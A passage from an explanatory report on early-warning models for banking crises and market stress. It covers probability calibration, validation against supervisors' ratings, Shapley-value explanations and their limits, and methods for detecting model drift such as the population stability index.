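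Platt scaling is the other common remedy. The analyst takes cases that the model was not fitted on, in their natural proportions, and fits a small logit with the model's raw score s as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The two numbers a and b stretch and shift the scores to match the observed frequencies. This does not change the ranking of the banks, so the AUC stays the same. Schmitt refits a and b every month using only past data. Malikkidou and Strohbach describe no correction of either kind.

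Even a corrected model can go wrong when the rate of distress changes. In the later period of the EBA study, only 3.3 percent of observations were distressed. The undersampled forest had a Brier score of 0.105 in that period. Always forecasting the earlier average of 17.6 percent would have scored better, at 0.052. The forest ranked banks very well (AUC 0.93), but only 12 of its 58 warnings were correct. An official could use it to decide which banks to examine first, but not to estimate any bank's probability of distress.

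The simplest check of calibration is to group the forecast probabilities into bands and compare each band's average with how often the event occurred. Suss and Treitel used bands of five percentage points and found that the random forest, boosting, the logit and the support vector machine were all well calibrated. Their data were close to balanced, so they did not need to resample.

### When the target is the supervisor's own opinion

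The labels available for training a supervisory model are often the supervisors' own ratings. In *Approaching European Supervisory Risk Assessment with SupTech*, Guerra and colleagues (2022) used data that banks reported to Portugal's central bank between March 2014 and August 2021, which came to 9,262 rows and 82,576 columns after cleaning. Their model learns to reproduce the grades assigned in the supervisory process, on a four-step scale from low to high risk, separately for credit, market, operational and profitability risk. Guerra and colleagues conclude that they modelled the process successfully, and propose the model as an early-warning system.

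A test against supervisors' past ratings measures how closely a model agrees with them. Suppose ten out of 100 banks later get into trouble, and supervisors had rated six of those ten as high risk. A model that copies the ratings exactly gets a perfect score but misses the other four banks. A model that flagged those six and three more of the ten would score lower, because the test would count the three additional correct warnings as errors.

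A model trained on supervisors' ratings can still be useful between reviews, which for the largest British banks used to be up to three years apart, because it could apply the same standard to every bank each quarter. But if its output starts to influence the ratings, and the next version is trained on those ratings, the model and the supervisors will agree more often even if neither has become more accurate.

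The British study has some of the same problem and examines it. It reviews the official reports on Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS, the three large banks that got into trouble in the crisis, and finds that the supervisors' scores had classed them appropriately. However, the high score it cites for Northern Rock is from the third quarter of 2007, when the run on the bank took place. The study also compares the scores with a standard measure of how far a bank's returns can fall before they use up its capital. The correlation had the right sign but was weak, at −0.24.

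The scores also rose across the whole industry once the crisis began, and supervision became stricter after Northern Rock. The forest's most important indicator was growth in average real earnings in Britain, which is the same for every bank in a given quarter. The forest may therefore have partly learned how supervisors' caution moves with the economy. When Suss and Treitel used only data from mid-2009 onwards, after most of the change in supervision, the forest was no longer significantly better than the logit, although the smaller sample may also explain that.

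The EBA definition relies on reported figures instead of opinions, which is an improvement, but the authorities still set part of the threshold. For example, a bank with a core capital ratio of 12 percent whose requirements and guidance add up to 11.4 percent has 0.6 points to spare and counts as sound. If the authorities raise the countercyclical buffer by 0.25 points, the bank has only 0.35 points to spare and counts as distressed, although nothing about the bank has changed.

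Validators can avoid this circularity by testing the model against events that supervisors do not decide, such as large losses, emergency borrowing or failure. They should score the supervisors' ratings on the same events to see whether the model would have added anything to them. Such events will be few, so several countries may need to pool their records. In the meantime, staff can follow up the banks on which the model and the supervisors disagree most and record which turned out to be right.

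### Forecasting stress in three US markets

In the BIS working paper *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built daily indices of conditions in the market for US government bonds (Treasuries), the foreign-exchange market around the dollar, and the money markets, where institutions borrow for short periods. Each index combines measures of volatility, trading costs, and price gaps that traders would normally close at once. Zero means average conditions, and positive values mean strain.

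They forecast how bad conditions could plausibly get, instead of the average outcome. The 90th percentile is the level that the index should exceed only one time in ten. To score such a forecast they use quantile loss. For a forecast q of percentile τ and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

With τ at 0.9 and a forecast of 1, the loss is 0.9 if the outcome is 2 and only 0.1 if the outcome is 0. Because of this asymmetry, a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting their actual estimate of the 90th percentile. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit when the outcome is below it. These effects balance on average when outcomes are above the forecast exactly a tenth of the time.

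The researchers trained each model on the latest 84 months of data, forecast one to 12 months ahead, then moved the training window forward a month and repeated. This gave 153 test windows for the shortest horizon and 142 for the longest. The benchmark was an autoregressive model, which predicts each index from the latest values of the three indices. A linear model with 44 indicators fitted past data better than the benchmark but predicted worse. Its loss was 18 percent higher than the benchmark's for Treasuries at 12 months.

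The random forest used the same long list of indicators but avoided that problem. Its best reported result was a loss 27 percent lower than the benchmark's when forecasting the 90th percentile of foreign-exchange stress three months ahead. In that market its advantage kept growing up to a horizon of 11 months. In money markets it tied with the benchmark at one month and was significantly better from two months on. For Treasuries it was not significantly better, and its median forecasts were slightly worse.

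These results favor the forest over a very simple model and over one that is prone to overfitting because it estimates 44 weights from 84 months of data. Aldasoro and colleagues did not test a linear model with a penalty like the one Lang and colleagues use. That comparison would show whether the forest does better because it captures complicated patterns or only because it ignores useless indicators.

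All three indices jumped in the 2008 crisis and in March 2020. The foreign-exchange index also rose during the European debt crisis and again in 2015 and 2016, and the Treasury index rose slightly after the bond sell-off of 2013. Aldasoro and colleagues report average forecast losses but do not break them down by episode, so it is unclear which of these increases the random forest predicted.

The study could not test the forest on the 2008 crisis, because the data begin in 2003 and each model needs 84 months of training data, so the earliest possible test forecast dates from the end of 2009. By early 2020 the training window reached back only to 2013 and no longer included the 2008 crisis. A forest of this kind builds its forecasts from outcomes in its training data and cannot exceed the largest of them. In early 2020 it could therefore have warned that conditions might become as bad as the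 worst months since 2013, but no worse. A central bank that wants such a model for extreme events should keep past crises in the training data.

### Stress in the US stock market

Schmitt's model estimates the chance that the next month will be a stress month for US shares. He counts a month as stressed if the market falls by at least 5 percent or if its volatility is in the top tenth of all months so far. Its ten indicators summarise how individual shares behave, for example how widely their returns differ and how many fall by 5 percent or more in a day. The main model is a logit with the same kind of penalty that Lang and colleagues use. He refitted it every month and tested it on the months from 2005 to 2024.

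The penalised logit had an AUC of 0.800. A simple logit that used only the previous month's return and volatility had 0.752, a boosted-tree model 0.756 and the random forest 0.727. None of the differences from the simple logit was statistically significant, even with 239 months of forecasts, because only 38 of those months were stressed. The 95 percent interval for the penalised logit's advantage in AUC over the simple logit runs from −0.05 to 0.15.

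The forecasts of the penalised logit, sorted by size, show where it can be trusted:

| Forecast chance of stress | Months | Average forecast | Stress followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 3% | 1 month (3%) |
| 5% to 10% | 83 | 7% | 6 months (7%) |
| 10% to 20% | 64 | 14% | 10 months (16%) |
| 20% to 40% | 28 | 28% | 7 months (25%) |
| 40% and above | 27 | 70% | 14 months (52%) |

Forecast probabilities of up to 40 percent are close to the observed frequency of stress. Above that, the model overestimates the probability of stress, and those are the months in which an official would be most inclined to act. With a warning threshold of 20 percent, the model would have given 55 warnings, of which 21 were right, and missed 17 of the 38 stress months.

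Schmitt notes that the index rose ahead of major episodes, with the largest spikes in 2008–2009 and 2020, and that high readings come in clusters. Stress months cluster too, so some of the correct warnings probably came after an episode had started. A validator should score the first month of each episode separately, because by the second month the stress is visible without a model.

### Which systems are in use

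The Bank of England, the EBA, the BIS and the European Central Bank publish these papers as the views of their authors, and none of the authors reports that supervisors use the model. The clearest evidence of use still comes from the Federal Reserve, whose SABR and BETR models help examiners decide which banks need attention. Suss and Treitel cite publications from 2003 on older linear systems at the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

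Guerra and colleagues cite a survey that counted 71 machine-learning projects among supervisors in December 2021, up from 12 in 2019. The survey lists a tool at Brazil's central bank that searches a bank's entire loan book for losses the bank has not recognised, and one at the Bank of Spain that maps the links between borrowers. Both help supervisors find problems in a bank's existing loans, but as described, neither estimates the chance that the bank will fail.

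## What does an explanation of a model's output tell a supervisor?

An explanation of a model's output usually shows which indicators raised or lowered one estimate, and by how much. Officials can use it to see what the model responded to, but not to judge whether the estimate is right, and it is a poor guide to what would prevent a crisis.

Validators use explanations to find models that make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Bluwstein and colleagues checked that their crisis model was not using global credit growth to identify the calendar year. They plotted the variable's contribution to each estimate against its value, and the contribution rose smoothly. If the model had memorised 2006 and 2007, the plot would probably have shown isolated jumps at the values for those years.

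A committee also has to defend its decisions in public. Raising the countercyclical capital buffer imposes costs on banks, and Bluwstein and colleagues argue that officials who take such measures should give the public an economic rationale, which a probability alone does not provide.

A bank that disputes a model's estimate for it will ask what it could have done differently, and sometimes there is nothing it could have done. For example, the Bank of England's random forest relied most on national earnings growth, which would tell the bank little about itself.

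*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, distinguishes interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings, as with a logit or a short decision tree. It is explainable if someone can give reasons for its output, perhaps by applying a second method afterwards, as analysts do with a random forest. The paper concerns models at banks and insurers, but the distinction applies equally to an authority's own models.

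### How to calculate a Shapley value

The most common method of explaining an estimate afterwards comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the indicators, and the winnings are the gap between the model's estimate for one case and its average estimate. The Shapley value of indicator j is

φ_j = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

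There are n indicators. S is any group of them that leaves out j, |S| is the number of indicators in the group, and f(S) is the model's estimate using only that group. The last bracket is the change in the estimate from adding j to the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the indicators in which exactly the members of S come before j. The formula is equivalent to adding the indicators one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the estimate changes when j is added, and averaging the changes.

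An invented model that uses two signals estimates a crisis probability of 4 percent with neither signal, 10 percent with fast credit growth alone, 8 percent with an inverted yield curve (short-term interest rates higher than long-term ones) alone, and 30 percent with both. The two signals can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Credit growth adds | Yield curve adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit growth first | 10 − 4 = 6 points | 30 − 10 = 20 points |
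| Yield curve first | 30 − 8 = 22 points | 8 − 4 = 4 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14 points | 12 points |

The two values add up to 26 points, the full rise from 4 to 30 percent. Shapley values always add up this way, which is one reason they are popular.

A committee that saw only the 14 and the 12 could easily misread them as two separate problems of similar size. Alone, the first signal would add 6 points and the second 4. The other 16 points appear only when both signals are present, and the formula splits them equally. The Shapley-Taylor index, an extension of the formula, gives the 6, the 4 and the 16 separately, which is more useful to a committee.

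If credit growth returned to normal, the estimate would fall from 30 to 8 percent, which is 22 points rather than 14, because the combination would disappear too. A bank that asks what it should change therefore needs a different kind of answer, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. It gives the smallest change in the inputs that would change the result. The danger for a supervisor is that the bank may use this answer to improve the reported figure without becoming safer.

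Real models cannot run with an indicator left blank, so Bluwstein and colleagues fill each gap with the values observed in the training data, one after another, and average the resulting estimates. The explanation therefore always compares a case with a set of background observations. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, points out that different backgrounds produce different Shapley values, all of them valid. An analyst who explains a 2026 estimate against all years since 1870 and again against the past 20 years will get two different sets of values, so the documentation should state which background the staff used.

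The amount of computation doubles with every added indicator. Twelve indicators form 4,096 possible groups, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. The 33 indicators in the EBA's study of bank distress form more than eight billion. The usual software, SHAP, therefore relies on random sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

### What the crisis model responded to

Bluwstein and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bank of England or the ECB, applied this method to extremely randomised trees, their best model in cross-validation. They ranked its 12 indicators by the average absolute size of their contributions. The top four were the global and domestic versions of the yield curve's slope (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term one) and of the growth of credit relative to GDP. Together these four accounted for 63 percent of all contributions. The two global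 indicators also ranked highest in the other four types of model whose contributions they compared, including the logit.

The explanations for single countries fit what economic historians know. Domestic credit contributed strongly to the warning for Sweden before its 1991 crisis, while global credit contributed most to its warning before 2008. Domestic credit also contributed strongly to the warning before 2008 for Spain, which had a housing bubble. In Germany and Switzerland, credit was falling relative to GDP at that time, but their banks had large exposures abroad. Knowing that a warning comes mainly from global credit helps officials choose a remedy, because German officials, for example, cannot slow lending in the rest of the world.

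A straight line explains only 40 percent of the variation in global credit's contribution, while a curve explains 92 percent. Bluwstein and colleagues conclude that sustained credit growth below about 3 percent a year is usually harmless, and that crisis risk rises sharply when growth is well above that.

That threshold probably reflects the 2008 crisis more than a general rule, since global credit was dominant only before 2008. The indicator is the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over two years, so 3 percent a year presumably means a rise of about six points. Global credit rose by only 4.2 points on average in the pre-crisis years in the data, so many crises must have followed growth below the threshold.

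The model's estimates of crisis risk rose most when domestic credit was growing fast and the global yield curve was flat or inverted, and most crises in the data came in those conditions. This combination accounted for 7.4 percent of all contributions, more than any single indicator outside the top four. When global and domestic credit growth were both high, the estimates rose by slightly less than the sum of the two separate effects.

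A flat domestic yield curve mattered more when interest rates were low. Bluwstein and colleagues suggest that investors who earn little on safe assets take more risk to raise their returns. The pattern was not statistically significant with inflation-adjusted rates, which they consider consistent with investors aiming for a fixed nominal return.

### Testing whether a contribution is reliable

Shapley values measure how much an indicator moves a model's estimate, whether or not the estimate is accurate, so a large value doesn't show that the model's reliance on the indicator is justified. Joseph devised the Shapley regression to test this. The analyst trains the model on one part of the data, calculates Shapley values for the rest, and then runs an ordinary regression of the actual outcomes on those values. If the model has learned perfectly from an indicator, its coefficient should be close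 to 1. If the indicator's contributions are noise, the coefficient should be close to 0.

Bluwstein and colleagues used a logit for the last step and rescaled the Shapley values, so their coefficients need not be near 1. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if the contributions carried no information about crises.

| Indicator | Share of all contributions | Coefficient | p-value |
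|---|---|---|---|
| Global yield-curve slope | 23% | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Global credit growth | 18% | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| Domestic yield-curve slope | 11% | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Domestic credit growth | 11% | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Debt service ratio | 5% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Investment | 4% | 0.18 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, the debt service ratio moved the estimates slightly more than investment did, but the test showed no clear link between the ratio's contributions and actual crises. An official who had to justify a warning could therefore cite investment with more confidence.

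The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The standard errors account for repeated estimates of the same country-year, but they treat Sweden in 2006 and Denmark in 2006 as independent observations, although both preceded the same international crisis.

Joseph also requires the test set to be much smaller than the training set if the model's error shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For example, if the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, a model trained on 1,000 observations can be tested on at most 100. Bluwstein and colleagues trained on about 1,000 country-years and tested on about 250 at a time, which meets the condition only if the error shrinks a good deal faster than in this example. A validator can estimate how fast the error shrinks by training the model on samples of increasing size.

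### Indicators that move together

Suppose that bank credit and total credit have always moved in step. A model that uses only bank credit, one that uses only total credit, and one that uses half of each will then give the same estimate for every past quarter. If credit adds 14 points to an estimate, the explanation may attribute all 14 to bank credit, all 14 to total credit, or seven to each, depending on the model. Each explanation is accurate for its own model, but an official cannot learn from any of them which kind of credit matters.

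Analysts also disagree about how to fill in a missing indicator when the others are correlated with it. They can draw its value from all past data, which may create combinations that never occur, such as record bank credit with very low total credit. Or they can draw only values that fit the known indicators, but then an indicator the model does not use can get a nonzero Shapley value. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that the two approaches agree when indicators are uncorrelated and diverge otherwise. *Feature Importance* (2023) adds that an indicator can have a large Shapley value even if the outcome does not depend on it.

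Bluwstein and colleagues assume that their indicators are independent, and defend this by noting that the same indicators dominate in every type of model. That argument is fair for the top four indicators but weak for the debt service ratio. They calculate the ratio by multiplying credit by the long-term interest rate and dividing by GDP, so it overlaps with two of the leading indicators by construction. In their logit, its weight fell from 0.62 to 0.16 as they added global credit and the two yield-curve slopes. Alessi and Detken's decision tree, which uses the level of the ratio instead of its recent change, splits first on debt service. An official who read only the explanation of Bluwstein and colleagues' model might wrongly conclude that debt burdens are unimportant.

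A simple remedy is to calculate one joint contribution for each group of overlapping indicators. Joseph suggests grouping mainly to save computing time, but it also removes the arbitrary split between the indicators. A statement such as "Credit and debt burdens added 15 points" is less precise than two separate figures but more reliable.

### The same warning with a different explanation

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the SHAP software repeatedly on the same trained model and the same case, changing only the random sample of 100 background cases. In their example, a neural network rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. In one run, the main reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another, none of these were among the main reasons, which were savings, the state of the applicant's bank account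 and credit history.

They also retrained the models with different random starting points. On datasets of roughly 400 and 1,000 cases, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did. On datasets of about 45,000 cases, the reverse was true. The crisis dataset has 1,249 country-years, so retraining is probably the greater concern for a central bank. The bank can largely avoid the sampling problem by using all its data as the background, but it has to retrain the model as new data arrive.

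Explanations appear to be less stable when the events being predicted are rare. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, studied British mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and found that explanations became less stable as defaults in the data became rarer. This held for both SHAP and LIME, which explains a case by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of it. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations* (2025) found that credit-scoring models trained to minimise the cost of each error were cheaper to use but had less stable explanations. Both findings come from consumer credit, but they are relevant to crisis models because fewer than 8 percent of the country-years in the crisis dataset came before a crisis, and an authority may want to penalise missed crises heavily in training.

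The ranking of indicators in the crisis model survived some retraining. Bluwstein and colleagues averaged it over 100 repetitions, and their main findings held when they fitted separate models to the years before and after the Second World War. But global credit became less important under their strictest form of cross-validation, which kept observations from the same year and the same crisis together. These checks concern the average over more than a thousand country-years, while a committee wants to know about one country now. Staff could refit the model many times, leaving out a different crisis each time, and report a range, such as credit growth adding between 9 and 18 points. They should also report how often the leading indicator changed, because Hwang and colleagues found that the usual measure of numerical distance between explanations can be small even when the top indicators are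 in a different order.

### A contribution is not a cause

An indicator can raise a model's estimate without helping to cause a crisis. Suppose an inverted yield curve added 12 points to the estimate, and a central bank responded by cutting short-term interest rates to remove the inversion. The estimate would fall, but cheaper short-term borrowing might encourage the risk-taking that Bluwstein and colleagues suspect is behind the pattern. They say their analysis does not necessarily show that these indicators cause crises.

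An inverted yield curve is a well-known predictor of recessions, and recessions often accompany crises, so the yield curve might predict crises only because it predicts recessions. The study ruled this out for the domestic slope, which still predicted crises that had no recession in the same year or the two years before. The global slope did not reliably predict those crises. It is the model's most important indicator, and it may therefore work partly as a warning of a global slowdown.

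*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that fixing the mathematical faults of these measures requires extra assumptions, for example about what causes what. More careful calculation will not help, because even exact Shapley values can credit an indicator that is irrelevant to a prediction and give nothing to one that matters, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves. The proof does not show that such cases are common in economic data.

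Supervisors have no agreed way to check an explanation, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A common test removes the indicators that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's estimate falls. But *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026), a study of how distress spreads among US banks, notes that the result depends on which values replace the removed ones, and that the field lacks standard protocols.

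The BIS's *Project Noor*, a partnership with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, is meant to fill part of this gap. It aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to examine banks' AI models, including their transparency, fairness and robustness. In August 2025 the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had not published results on the project's page. The project does not set standards, and it is aimed at banks' models, although an authority could presumably use the same tools on its own models.

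### Using a simple model from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explaining a black-box model afterwards is risky when the stakes are high. The explanation may not be faithful to the model, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise the problem. A logit avoids this because each indicator's contribution to the logarithm of the odds is its weight times its distance from the average. Officials can publish the weights, and a bank or a member of parliament can repeat the calculation.

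Correlated indicators can mislead readers of a simple model such as a logit too, as the weight on the debt service ratio shows. A single decision tree is even easier to follow but often predicts worse.

A basic logit also underestimates the risk from dangerous combinations of signals. Fitted to the first three estimates in the illustration above (4, 10 and 8 percent), it would put the probability with both signals at about 19 percent, rather than the illustration's 30 percent. If the true risk is 30 percent, a committee with a 25 percent threshold would miss the warning.

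Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks and insurers use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations, because a ban would deprive firms of better ways to manage risk. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and be subject to safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic cut-off in extreme conditions. By that performance requirement, an authority has little basis for relying on a complex model of banking crises, because its advantage over the logit in recursive tests was not statistically significant. The case is better for models of individual banks, where the random forest's lead was small but more consistent.

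An authority can also use the complex model only to improve or challenge the simple one, an option mentioned in the international guidance for insurance supervisors that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Alessi and Detken, for example, used a random forest to choose the indicators for their readable tree. Bluwstein and colleagues added a single term to their logit for the combination of a flat yield curve and low short-term rates, and it was statistically significant. In the illustration, a term for the two signals together, with a weight of about 0.6, would raise the logit's estimate from 19 to 30 percent, and anyone reading the formula could see that the combination had produced the warning.

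## How can a supervisor tell that a model has gone out of date?

The surest test is to compare the model's forecasts with what happened, but for a country-level crisis model that takes about three years. In the meantime, staff can check whether the data, the model's behaviour or the definitions behind them have changed. These checks are quick but cannot prove that a model is wrong. An early-warning system is supposed to react to unusual data, so staff still have to work out whether a change points to a dangerous boom or an outdated model.

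### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change that makes a model out of date. It can occur in the indicators, in the link between indicators and crises, or in how institutions define and report the data.

The pandemic changed the indicators. Britain's GDP fell by about 10 percent in 2020, while governments guaranteed loans to keep businesses from failing. In a country with credit of 150 and GDP of 100, a 5 percent rise in credit and a 10 percent fall in GDP would raise credit from 150 to 175 percent of GDP. New lending would explain only 7.5 of those 25 points, and the fall in GDP would explain the rest.

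Beutel and colleagues published the weights of their ten-indicator logit, so anyone can estimate how such a model would react. With every indicator at its average, the estimated risk is 6 percent. If the jump in the ratio pushed the credit gap up by 1.5 standard deviations, the estimate would rise to 12 percent, just above the model's threshold of 10.9 percent. If GDP were also four standard deviations below its trend, the estimate would reach 20 percent, and the committee would receive a warning of a lending boom during a slump. The weight on GDP is not statistically significant, however.

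The interest-rate rises of 2022 and 2023 changed the link between government bond holdings and bank failures. While rates were low, a bank with many government bonds looked safe because it could sell them quickly. The Federal Reserve then raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 5 percent, and existing bonds lost value. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank held more than half of its assets in securities, and its unrealised losses on them were nearly as large as its capital. A model trained on data from the 2010s would probably have counted those holdings as a strength.

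Depositors also left faster than before. Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion, about 9 percent of its deposits, over ten days in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023, and Signature Bank lost about a fifth the next day. A bank that can pay out 30 percent of its deposits would last about a month at Washington Mutual's pace and little more than a day at Silicon Valley Bank's. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both relied heavily on large uninsured deposits, so the link may have changed mainly for banks like them.

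The link between an indicator and the risk of a crisis can also change slowly. Banks hold more capital than they did before 2008, so a lending boom of the same size may now be less dangerous than the crisis data suggest.

Reporting changed during the pandemic too. The EBA told banks that a payment holiday under a general scheme did not automatically put a loan in default, and Germany suspended the duty to file for insolvency for many companies. A low bad-loan ratio in 2020 was therefore not quite comparable to one in 2019. Staff can usually detect this kind of drift by reading the reporting rules, and they need a log of such changes. When a statistical office publishes both the old and the new version of a series for the same quarters, staff can also measure the size of the break.

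### Why outcomes arrive too late

The wait for an outcome depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The table shows when staff could be sure that a signal given in early 2024 was a false alarm.

| Model | How far ahead a crisis, distress or stress may come | False alarm certain by |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt, US stock market | One month | Early 2024 |
| Lang and colleagues, single banks | Eight quarters | Early 2026 |
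| Beutel and colleagues, countries | 12 quarters | Early 2027 |
| Alessi and Detken, countries | Four years | Early 2028 |

In December 2026, a central bank that uses a pre-crisis window of 5 to 12 quarters still can't tell whether its signals from early 2024 were wrong, because the 12 quarters haven't yet passed. A forecaster in early 2006 had the same problem and could generally learn only from data up to early 2003.

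Staff can also confirm that a quarter was pre-crisis sooner than they can confirm that it was calm. If a crisis begins in the third quarter of 2007, they can immediately label the eight quarters from late 2004 to mid-2006 as pre-crisis. But in a country without a crisis, they have to wait the full 12 quarters before they can label a quarter calm. A report written in late 2007 using every label known by then would contain almost no calm quarters after 2004, so nobody could calculate a false-alarm rate for that period. Staff should score only quarters whose full window has closed, and separately list any pre-crisis quarters confirmed earlier.

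Staff may learn little even after a prediction window has closed, because the countries in the Bundesbank study had a crisis only about once every 30 years. They can get earlier evidence by also scoring the model against milder events, such as large loan losses or emergency borrowing from the central bank. A model may predict these events well and still miss a crisis, so this check only supplements the slower test against actual crises.

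### The population stability index

Banks monitor their credit-scoring models with a measure that needs no outcomes. Staff divide the cases used to build the model into groups, such as bands of estimated risk, then sort today's cases into the same bands and compare the shares. The population stability index is

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is a group's expected share, a is its actual share today and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a model's builders set four risk bands so that each held 25 percent of countries.

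| Risk band | Expected share | Share today | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary limits to Lewis (1994). Staff need take no action when the value is below 0.10, should investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model when it is above 0.25. The example falls just under the upper limit.

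The index does not show the direction of the change. If the shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent instead, the index would still be 0.228, even though countries would have moved towards low risk. A committee should always see the table along with the index.

The limits also ignore the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that banks use them without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, still describe a team that treats 0.10 as its warning line, and argue for checks with a statistical basis.

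If nothing has changed, the number of cases times the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared random errors. The index then averages about (number of groups − 1) / (number of cases). With ten groups and 30 countries, the average is about 0.30, so chance alone would often take the index past the alarm level. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several settings. With 50 observations and no real change, the index passed 0.25 in 24 percent of samples when there were ten groups, but in only 2 percent when there were five.

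Under the same distribution, a value at least as high as the 0.228 in the example would occur by chance about 21 percent of the time with 20 countries and about 8 percent of the time with 30. With 100 banks, it would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The index is therefore much better suited to a model of individual banks than to a model of countries.

Even these figures are too optimistic for countries, because the calculation assumes that cases are independent, and a global shock moves most countries together. Pooling eight quarters for 15 countries gives 120 observations, but far fewer of them are independent. Using fewer groups reduces the noise but hides movement within the top group, where the warnings come from.

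Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the use of these limits on large samples. When they simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.10, only 0.03 percent of samples of 500 exceeded 0.25. This is less of a fault than it sounds, because a large sample measures the index accurately and should give a value near 0.10. But supervisors cannot use a universal limit to decide whether a shift of that size matters.

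Under their alternative, the institution first decides how far any group's share may move, for example by 5 percentage points, and then calculates a limit that depends on the number of cases and groups. An alarm means that the shift is probably larger than the institution is willing to tolerate. In the example, the top band grew by 15 percentage points, which a supervisor can discuss more easily than an index of 0.228.

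### Watching the model itself

Staff can also refit the model every quarter and track its weights. Beutel and colleagues did this for the quarters from 2005 to 2016. They measured their indicators in standard deviations, so the weights are comparable.

| Indicator | Weight, full sample | Standard deviation across refits |
|---|---|---|
| Current account relative to GDP | −0.63 | 0.08 |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.53 | 0.03 |
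| Investment-to-GDP gap | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| House-price gap | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Inflation | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Real short-term interest rate | 0.01 | 0.09 |

All four large weights were steady. The weights on inflation and interest rates moved by at least their own size, so the data barely determine whether either indicator raises or lowers the risk. These two indicators changed the most in 2022.

Steady weights are weaker evidence that a model is still up to date than they appear to be. Each refit shares nearly all its data with the one before, so the weights would move slowly even if the model were going out of date. The weight on the credit gap has a standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, of 0.10, which is three times the weight's variation across refits. Refitting also requires labels, which arrive with a delay, so a refit at the end of 2022 could generally use no data from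 after 2019.

Shapley values avoid that delay because staff can calculate them for the current quarter without knowing the outcome. If credit has contributed most to a country's estimate for ten years and the yield curve suddenly contributes more, someone should find out why. The comparison works only if staff use the same background observations each time.

Flagging inputs outside the training range is the simplest check, and perhaps the most useful in a shock. It has to use the raw figures, because capping can hide extreme values. Beutel and colleagues cap their data at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so the largest credit gap left is 3.19 standard deviations. With the other indicators at their averages, that gap gives an estimate of 25 percent. A gap of five standard deviations would give 47 percent without the cap, but a system that applied the old cap to new data would still report 25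 percent. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because no country in the data has had a gap that large.

A combination can be new even when each indicator is within its usual range. One measure of this is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how indicators normally move together. For two standardised indicators x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

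Suppose credit and house prices have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If credit is 1.5 above and house prices are 1.5 below, D² is 22.5, and the training data almost certainly contain nothing like it.

Running a second type of model alongside the main one can expose the same problem. As an indicator moves beyond the training range, a logit continues to raise its estimate, but a random forest's estimate levels off at the value it learned from the most extreme training cases. A sudden gap between the two often means that both are working outside the data they were trained on. Agreement between them is less informative, because two models trained on the same crises can make the same mistake.

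### How the models behaved after 2020

There is little published evidence, especially for country-level models. None of the four comparisons of machine learning with the logit covers the pandemic or the rate rises.

The yield curve offers a partial check. Its global slope was the most important indicator in the model by Bluwstein and colleagues, and in 2022 and 2023 the curve inverted in the United States and Germany, meaning that short-term interest rates rose above long-term ones. No wave of banking crises like that of 2008 followed within two years, although some lists may count the American bank failures and the rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023. This does not show that the model failed, because its estimates were highest when an inverted curve coincided with fast credit growth, and inflation was pushing credit down relative to GDP in many countries at the time. A supervisor would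 have to run the model on those years to know whether it did.

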